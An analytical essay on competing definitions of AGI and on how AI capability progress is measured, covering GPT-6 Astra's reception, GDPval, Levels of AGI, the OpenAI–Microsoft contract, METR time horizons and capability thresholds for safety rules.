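When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, whose games Astra had just nearly completed, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports all three.

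Brockman and Huang did not say what they meant by AGI. In March, Huang had taken it to mean the ability to create a $1 billion company (Fortune, 2026), and he said then that it had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). He has now said twice in six months that AGI has arrived. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February (The Next Web, 2026), which gives Huang a reason to favor the claim but doesn't make it false.

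The AGI Society, a research organisation, responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an ordinary American home. It also lists ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The AGI Society concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. More results would not have settled whether Astra qualifies, because someone would still have to decide which abilities, such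 as making coffee, are necessary.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition contains a value judgment because it puts economic productivity ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgment.

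Johnson's objection needs a qualification, since nurses and childminders do economically valuable work too. The charter leaves out care only when nobody pays for it. But it doesn't say how to add up different kinds of work, and the obvious method, adding up wages, gives badly paid work little weight. Suppose a town has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 analysts who earn $90,000. An AI that outperforms all the analysts and none of the care workers would outperform humans at two-thirds of this work measured by wages, but only 40% measured by number of workers.

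| How the town measures work | Share the AI does better |
|---|---|
| Number of workers | 40% |
| Wages | 67% |
| Wages after analysts' pay falls to $20,000 | 31% |

An AI that can do analysis but not care work could count as AGI if "most" work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. If analysis pays three times as much as care, measuring by wages treats an hour of analysis as worth three hours of care. Wages partly reflect how many people are able and willing to do a job, so low pay for care doesn't show that people could easily do without it.

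The last row is stranger because the AI can stop being AGI through its own success. If it competes with the analysts and drives down their pay, their work becomes a smaller share of all wages, and the AI no longer qualifies. Fixing a date avoids this. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold used in forecasting, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. But a fixed date also preserves whatever was odd or unfair about pay in 2025.

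### How GDPval chose its tasks

OpenAI's best-known attempt to measure valuable work is GDPval, a benchmark released in September 2025. Its builders started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), such as manufacturing, finance and health care. In each sector they identified the occupations with the highest total wages and kept those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, film editors and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief.

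To score a model on GDPval, professionals compare its work with that of a human expert in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work at least as good. When GDPval came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with about 48%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The results tables in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include GDPval.

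An improvement from 48% to 83% in six months is remarkable, and blind comparison by experienced professionals is a much better test of useful work than a multiple-choice exam. But each step in choosing the tasks left something out. The rule about sectors excluded construction and restaurants, and the rule about digital tasks excluded cleaners and bus drivers. Nurses remained, but their tasks have to end in something like a document, so a model can earn credit for writing a care plan but not for calming a frightened patient. GDP also omits unpaid work, such as looking after a child at home, though it includes an estimated rent for homes that people own and live in.

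GDPval selects occupations partly by their wages but gives each one the same number of tasks, so wages don't affect how much each occupation counts toward the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of comparisons for software developers and 50% for film editors. With equal weights, it scores 70%. If developers as a group earn nine times as much as editors, weighting by wages would give 86%. Neither figure is more accurate. A film studio would care mostly about the 50%, while a finance ministry predicting tax revenue would probably prefer the wage-weighted score.

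GDPval also can't show that a system meets the charter's definition. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so a system could outperform people at every task in those occupations and still fall short of "most". Such a system would probably do well in many other office jobs too, but someone would have to check. And because GDPval supplies the instructions and the files, it leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants.

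Astra's results on tests of longer office work were less impressive than its score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench but gave no human scores, so these results can't show whether Astra outperforms humans. Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That seems right, although the evidence doesn't rule out that it does so for digital work.

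### Levels and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaces a single threshold with two scales, one for how broad a system's abilities are and one for how good they are. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person. It is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system that translates from Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish.

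Morris and colleagues reject economic value as the sole criterion because people also value other things. They count learning new skills as a cognitive task, so a system that can't learn on the job loses credit. They leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this omission puzzling, since it's no harder to check whether a robot has made coffee than whether a chatbot has written a good letter.

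The word "most" can also produce odd rankings. Suppose system A beats 95% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks but only 10% of them on the rest, while system B matches the median on every task. A is rated Expert and B only Competent, even though most skilled adults would outperform A on 40% of the tasks.

*Levels of AGI* rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. Astra is surely better than that at mathematics and programming, but whether it is Competent overall depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues described the qualities of a good list but did not supply one. In March 2026 other DeepMind researchers proposed a more detailed scheme, which divides cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults instead of skilled ones. This will often be an easier standard, since the average adult is usually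 worse at a task than someone who has practised it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University think that quality should not be part of the definition. They argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A five-year-old is a good example for his side, because she can talk about almost anything, mostly not very well, and nobody concludes that her intelligence is narrow.

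The history of the term only partly supports this view. Physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but it caught on after Shane Legg suggested it in 2002 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted to distinguish broad AI from narrow AI. But Goertzel, in an account that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, describes the book as being about "broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", so the idea also included a level of capability.

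Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to the essay's claim that models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but didn't explain why these matter less than translation or writing code. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than current models do, but the essay's definition doesn't require such efficient learning.

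| Definition | What it counts | What it leaves out | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Work that people pay for | Unpaid care, and any ability without a market | Not established |
| *Levels of AGI* | Cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Physical skill | At least Emerging; higher levels depend on the tasks |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth of topics and tasks | Reliability, physical skill and learning on the job | AGI, like the models of 2023 |

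### A definition in a contract

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave the definition of AGI financial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and got special access to OpenAI's technology that would last only until OpenAI reached AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports suggest that OpenAI would decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had some reason to declare AGI early, a decision Microsoft would have had strong reason to oppose.

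In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This doesn't work as a definition of intelligence, because a mediocre system with enough subscribers could qualify and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might not. It makes more sense in a contract, since profits are easier to estimate than generality and the investors presumably cared most about being repaid.

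In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep rights until 2032 to models developed after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. A panel can remove OpenAI's conflict of interest, but honest experts could still disagree about the same system if they define AGI differently.

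No verdict from the panel is publicly known. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying their remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents contain no reason for the changes and no indication of whether the panel still has a role. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. A year earlier, the same remark about an "AGI era" could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

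### Whether any definition avoids such choices

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is valuable to some group of people. This is easy to see in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. They find less obvious choices in other definitions, such as whether a machine has to think as people do or only produce the same results, and whether intelligence belongs only to individuals or also to groups.

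Whether a group of models can count as AGI matters for judging Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof is excellent evidence of AGI if a company's whole collection of models can count, as a research team can count as intelligent, but it is little evidence about Astra if AGI has to be a single model.

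Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also examine definitions that seem neutral. *Levels of AGI* aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But a scale that is good for one of these purposes may be bad for another. An investor following progress wants to know what a model can usually do, while someone worried about biological weapons wants to know the worst it could help with even once. Choosing one scale for both requires deciding whose needs to prioritize.

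This is a strong argument against calling any one definition the neutral one, but a weaker argument that every choice within a definition is a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues often show that a choice has social consequences, for example that defining AGI by results draws funding away from research on consciousness. But a choice can have such consequences and still have a purely epistemic reason. Insurers benefit when meteorologists measure rainfall the same way everywhere, yet the meteorologists may only want to know how much it rained. Similarly, researchers may define AGI by results because they can't observe a model's thinking.

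Because companies and technical experts write most definitions of AGI, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to take part too. They cite the economist Bina Agarwal's study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Many groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man, although women used the forests most, and this made the groups less fair and less efficient. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest using elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, rather than a referendum on AGI, to combine expert advice with public judgment.

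They also doubt that openness about values is enough. In research on international climate reports, Ahmad Elabbar found that lay readers often can't use a disclosed assumption, because working out what would follow from a different assumption takes specialist knowledge. The same is probably true here. A care worker can read in GDPval's description that its tasks are digital, but she can't easily tell how GPT-5.4 would have done on her own tasks.

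Public participation seems most important when a definition has legal force. If a government planned to tax companies that had built AGI and spend the money on retraining, citizens could reasonably insist that the threshold for AGI include care. They couldn't decide by vote whether Astra is good at care, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't suggest that they could. The case for an assembly is much weaker when a researcher defines AGI for one paper, since readers who dislike the definition can ignore it.

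### Declaring a definition

A defender of neutral measurement can accept that defining AGI involves choices and recommend declaring a definition. If AGI is defined as matching the median skilled adult's performance on a particular list of 500 tasks, then "Astra is AGI" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of the list. A psychologist can make the same kind of conditional claim about intelligence defined by ten subtests.

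In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones examines how clear definitions of artificial general intelligence are, using a framework that rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies how far a system must act on its own, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether it stays comparable over time.

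| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks the claimant picks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
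| Chollet's efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then tests a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could succeed only under the definition in the top row. It failed under the ten-domain score, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires AI systems to match that adult in every domain, including memory. The claim sounds convincing because it combines a demanding standard of comparison with only those tasks that suit the machine.

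The framework also covers who wrote a definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn the answers into a score, because a definition from an interested company can still be good. That makes the questions useful, since asking them would have exposed the problem with OpenAI's original role in the Microsoft agreement without anyone having to prove bad faith.

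So far one person has chosen the definitions, written the criteria and assigned all the ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that others might rate the definitions differently. The criteria are meant to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Someone who wants an early warning of danger would rate the definitions differently, because for that purpose a vague definition that leads to too many alarms may be better than a precise one that leads to an alarm too late.

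The ten-domain score and Chollet's definition get identical ratings, although they measure quite different things, so clarity is no basis for choosing between them. A declared definition can turn an argument about a word into two separate questions, whether the system meets the definition and whether the definition suits the purpose. People can use evidence to answer the first, and those with different purposes can answer the second differently without contradicting one another.

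As with g, this works only if people state the definition along with the claim. If someone writes that "AGI has arrived" without defining it, some readers will imagine a machine that can do their job and others a machine that is conscious.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI is here often complain that sceptics keep changing the standard. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mere mechanical skill. Scientific American gives the example of the Turing test, which was the main benchmark of machine intelligence for decades, yet hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025.

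Some changes in what counts as a sign of general intelligence are ordinary learning from evidence. Before computers played chess well, all good players were people who could also hold a conversation and plan a holiday, so chess seemed a reasonable sign of general ability. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could only play chess. Anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines had learned something about chess, just as a doctor stops relying on a symptom after finding it in healthy patients.

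Dropping a test because a machine has passed it looks more like evasion when the critic can't say what the machine still lacks. It also helps to check whether the critic stated the new requirement before seeing the result. Marcus does fairly well by this standard. He and Brundage published their ten tasks long before Astra existed, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI.

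Another way to check a definition of AGI is to ask whether people would meet its requirements. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of Marcus's tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. They include writing Pulitzer-level books and making Nobel-level discoveries, which almost no person could do. Marcus can fairly say that he hasn't changed his criteria, but they were very demanding from the start.

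Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Musser observes that the field used to redefine the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, and that AI companies now try to erase it. Huang's test of a billion-dollar company disappeared between March and September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". A standard that becomes easier or disappears just as a company wants to announce success deserves at least as much suspicion as one that becomes harder.

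In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region whose exact borders matter only when one gets near. Someone travelling from London to the Alps doesn't need to know which hill is the first Alpine one, because every plausible answer lies in the same direction, but near Grenoble the directions start to differ. Similarly, nobody in 2010 had to decide whether AGI must learn on the job, because no system came close with or without that requirement. By 2026 the requirement could change whether a system counted as AGI, so disagreement about it was to be expected.

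The comparison also suggests why the argument may not produce a single definition of AGI. A geologist, a ski company and a tax office can all draw the edge of the Alps differently and be right for their purposes. If the tax office subsidizes farmers who live in the mountains, it may have good reasons to redraw its line, but it should do so before the farmers apply. Aguilera Briones similarly asks that changes to AGI definitions apply only to future results and leave a public record. ARC Prize did this when it replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, but anyone can see when and why the test changed.

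## What a claim of capability progress can mean

People who disagree about where AGI begins can still agree that AI is improving. But they may mean that a system does a task it could not do before, that it scores higher on a fixed test, that its general ability has grown, or that AI has come closer to something people want. Each of these claims depends more on value judgments than the one before it, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported another.

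### From one task to a valued goal

Suppose a travel assistant could not book a train journey with two changes last year, and this year it can. Anyone can check this by requesting such a journey and seeing whether valid tickets arrive. People might disagree about whether a journey with a nine-hour wait counts, but they don't have to decide whether train travel is good to judge the claim.

The assistant's score on a fixed set of 100 journeys may also have risen from 40 to 70. Whoever chose the journeys may have cared about business trips and forgotten wheelchair users. The 30-point rise is still a fact about those journeys, and a wheelchair user can accept it and still find it irrelevant.

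A claim that the assistant's *general* ability has grown covers things nobody tested, such as calming a stranded passenger. If the assistant got better at some of these and worse at others, someone has to decide which matter more. A claim that it has brought the world closer to a valued goal also depends on the goal. Someone who wants everybody to travel and someone who wants fewer flights can draw opposite conclusions from the same booking figures. Once they name a goal, though, the distance from it is largely a matter of fact, because flights can be counted regardless of anyone's opinion of flying.

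Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, which turns a claim about a test into a claim about general ability. Users and policymakers want to know whether a model can file taxes or teach children mathematics, and rarely care about the test itself.

### Two skills and one index

Economists face a similar difficulty, called the index-number problem, when they measure the cost of living. If petrol doubles in price and bread hardly changes, the cost of living rises much more for someone who drives to work than for someone who walks. The two people agree about every price, but calculating a single inflation figure requires choosing a weight for petrol.

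Suppose an AI system rises from 20 to 80 in coding and from 30 to 33 in practical household tasks.

| Weight of coding / household tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 22.0 | 70.6 | 48.6 |
| 50 / 50 | 25.0 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| 20 / 80 | 28.0 | 42.4 | 14.4 |

A software company might use the top row and report that the system's ability has more than tripled, while someone caring for a frail parent might use the bottom row and report a rise of about half. Neither is mistaken, but "AI has tripled in ability" is true only for people whose priorities are close to the company's.

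Everyone can agree that the system has improved, because it gained in both skills. Nearly all would still agree if its household score had fallen from 30 to 27, since the total would rise for anyone who gives coding more than about 5% of the weight. If the household score had dropped to zero, the total would rise only for those who give coding more than a third of the weight, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the system had improved. Such disagreements are probably uncommon, because models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. This correlation makes rankings less sensitive to the choice of weights, but the size of a gain can still depend on them.

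The totals also treat a point in coding as equal to a point in household tasks. If the coding test has many questions of medium difficulty, a small improvement in a system could raise its score from 20 to 80, while gaining three points in household tasks might take years of work on robot hands.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids arbitrary points by using a unit from outside the test. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this distinction and adds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

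METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed about 26% of the time on a task that takes a person eight hours. It would give a horizon of about half a minute at 99% success, but that figure means little, because METR would need around 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty, to measure it.

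As with penalties for wrong answers, the right success threshold depends on how bad a failure would be. A programmer who can see at once whether her code runs may be happy with a model that fails half the time, but METR acknowledges that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

A 50% success rate can also mean that a system always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas the standard curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. An employer may therefore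 find a system very reliable for one job and useless for another, and trying again often won't help.

### Whose hours and which tasks

The professionals who set the human times have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, which would make the same model's horizon shorter. For about 29% of the 228 tasks in the version METR used for most of 2026, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

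METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that including them makes models' time horizons 28–47% longer. METR had grounds to exclude them, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

The choice of tasks matters even more. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR made them self-contained so that a computer can grade them. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, partly because of poor perception. On another benchmark, made up of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect working time.

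The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. In March, METR (2026) tried counting every attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

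| What changes | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Requiring 80% success | GPT-5 falls from 2 h 17 min to 25 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 h to 7 h 11 min |
| Fitting another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Shifting all human times by a typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
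| Testing visual computer use instead of software | 40–100 times shorter |

The growth rate is much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler recalculated how long horizons take to double and found that the result changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected if an error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, because 1, 2 and 4 hours show the same doubling as 2, 4 and 8. METR also reports similar growth at 50% and 80% success rates, and in other domains. But an error that depends on task length could change the trend. If METR's fastest testers mostly attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would have improved more than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

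A critic can also replace the human baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of the human testers. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with the testers. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would shrink to 35.9 minutes. Even this large change would delay the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

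But some doublings are larger steps than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding is a reason to doubt that a straight line on METR's chart means steady growth in ability.

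### The latest horizons

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR had put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. Horizons grow tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, but less than fourfold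 if they double every 6.5.

METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The claim that models can do far longer software tasks than a year ago therefore holds under all these changes, but "AI can do a week's work" doesn't hold when the tasks change from software to clicking through websites, or from checkable work to judgment. A manager who needs 80% reliability may also have to wait. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as it was for GPT-5, the first model to reach 40 hours at 80% success will arrive about nine months after the first to reach it at 50%, even at the faster rate of growth.

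### When progress looks sudden

How fast AI seems to improve can also depend on the metric. Suppose five successive models attempt addition problems with ten-digit answers, and they get 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of the digits right. If mistakes are independent, they get about 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 90% of whole answers right. Someone who marks only whole answers will see almost no success from the first two models and then rapid improvement.

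In 2022 researchers reported that many abilities appear abruptly as language models grow. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the abrupt gains became gradual. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported abrupt gains occurred under just two metrics, one of which requires an exact answer.

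Whether the leap is a mirage depends on what one wants to know. A bank has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for the bank the ability does appear suddenly. A forecaster should prefer the number of correct digits, which gives some warning that the ability is coming.

Later work supports part of the criticism. A harsh metric explains many sudden gains but not all of them. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed that several apparently sudden gains follow a smooth curve that researchers can predict from weaker models. But the same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models do better than guessing only once they predict text well enough, even under metrics that give partial credit.

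More recently, researchers have asked whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields well suited to training. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, did not speed up similarly, though there was too little earlier data to be sure. This is good evidence that some abilities have improved faster than before, but someone who cares mostly about nursing or teaching can't infer that progress in those fields has accelerated too.

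### Counting solved problems

A mathematical proof seems to leave less room for such disputes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's Claude.

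The ranking counts how often papers mention a problem. This is a reasonable sign of importance. For example, mathematicians often mention the Riemann hypothesis because other results depend on it. But an old problem has had longer to collect mentions than a new one, and a problem in a small field will rank low even if its solution would transform that field.

Changing the list shows how much this matters. Suppose a mathematician thinks half of the 32 solved problems are unimportant and replaces them with 16 unsolved ones. Her count of problems solved in six months falls to 16, which is still four times djbinder's previous record for a whole year. The record might also change with the list, but it would have to change a great deal to affect the comparison. So the ranking affects the claim that "about a third of the most important problems" were solved, but almost certainly not the claim that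 "far more famous problems than usual" were.

Anyone counting solved problems must also decide what to divide the count by. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the success rate to about 6%. A mathematician who hopes to rely on the model for her own problem needs these percentages, but a low success rate doesn't invalidate the solutions.

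It is harder to say how much closer this brings people to anything they want. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but so slightly that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson considers the lack of direct uses a poor objection, because people often find uses for mathematical ideas later, once they understand them.

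People can accept every theorem in the release and still value it differently, depending on how much they care about understanding the mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Someone who wants to know which statements are true has gained hundreds of answers, but someone who values mathematics because people come to understand it may have gained less, at least until they have studied the proofs. As djbinder points out, a theorem stays proved, so a later change in priorities can't undo the achievement, though it may be a small one under some priorities.

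### More code and somewhat more software

In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone could easily quote the first figure as a near-tripling of productivity, or the last result as proof that AI had achieved nothing.

The figures are compatible. Suppose a team used to write ten code changes a week and release all of them, although its reviewers could have checked 13. With AI it writes 28, but its reviewers can still check only 13, so it releases 13. Code written has risen by 180% and code released by 30%, and to release more, the team needs more reviewers rather than faster programmers. Alternatively, programmers may be putting more into each release, or writing code that nobody needs.

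Each measure also misses benefits to some people. A scientist who writes a program to sort her own data adds to coding activity but releases nothing. A release that fixes a dangerous fault counts as much as one that changes the colour of a button. Downloads depend on how much time people have for new software, and a tool for a rare disease may never have many users, however much it helps them.

The study is therefore strong evidence that programmers produce more code with AI, and fairly good evidence that they release more software. It is also evidence against the assumption that coding activity and useful results rise by the same proportion. To find out whether users are better off, researchers would have to ask what the users wanted and whether they got it.

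### Rules that depend on a level

Large gains on most measures show progress under most ways of weighting those measures. GPT-6 Astra, for example, far outscored its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 even with the less favourable of the two harnesses. But knowing that models are improving is often not enough to write a safety rule. The rule takes effect at a certain level of capability, so whoever writes it has to decide how to measure capability and what threshold to set.

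A combined score is a poor trigger for a limit because, as with the ten-domain AGI score, the choice of weights can determine which systems the limit covers. In the index example, the household tasks are also irrelevant to most dangers. Poor performance on them shouldn't lower a system's score when the concern is computer attacks, so a rule should be based on a test of the dangerous ability alone.

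A time horizon avoids the need to weight household tasks against coding, but it has wide error bars near the limit of the tasks. Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of 12 hours, with a range that reached 66 hours. A rule that applied from 40 hours would have covered it only if the rule used the upper end of the range. As with placing children in special schools, choosing which figure to use means deciding whether wrongly including a case is worse than wrongly leaving one out, and by how much.

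AI companies have acted on evidence of this kind. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models in 2025 with extra safeguards. The companies could not show that the models posed a risk, but they could not rule it out. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, much as Peckham put it on the schools that used IQ tests. That choice about risk is reasonable if the harm could be very large and the safeguards inconvenience users little.

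An error in a fast-growing measure also shifts the dates estimated from it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date of crossing any threshold by about four months. That may be tolerable in a forecast of the decade, but it could matter a lot to a regulator who inspects models once a year.

A rule could apply only after a model has completed a dangerous task in a controlled test, such as breaking into a well-defended copy of a bank's network. Such a result would be hard to dispute under any weighting, but it might come too late if other people already had access to the model. Rules meant to give earlier warning have to rely on less direct signs, which leave more room for disagreement.

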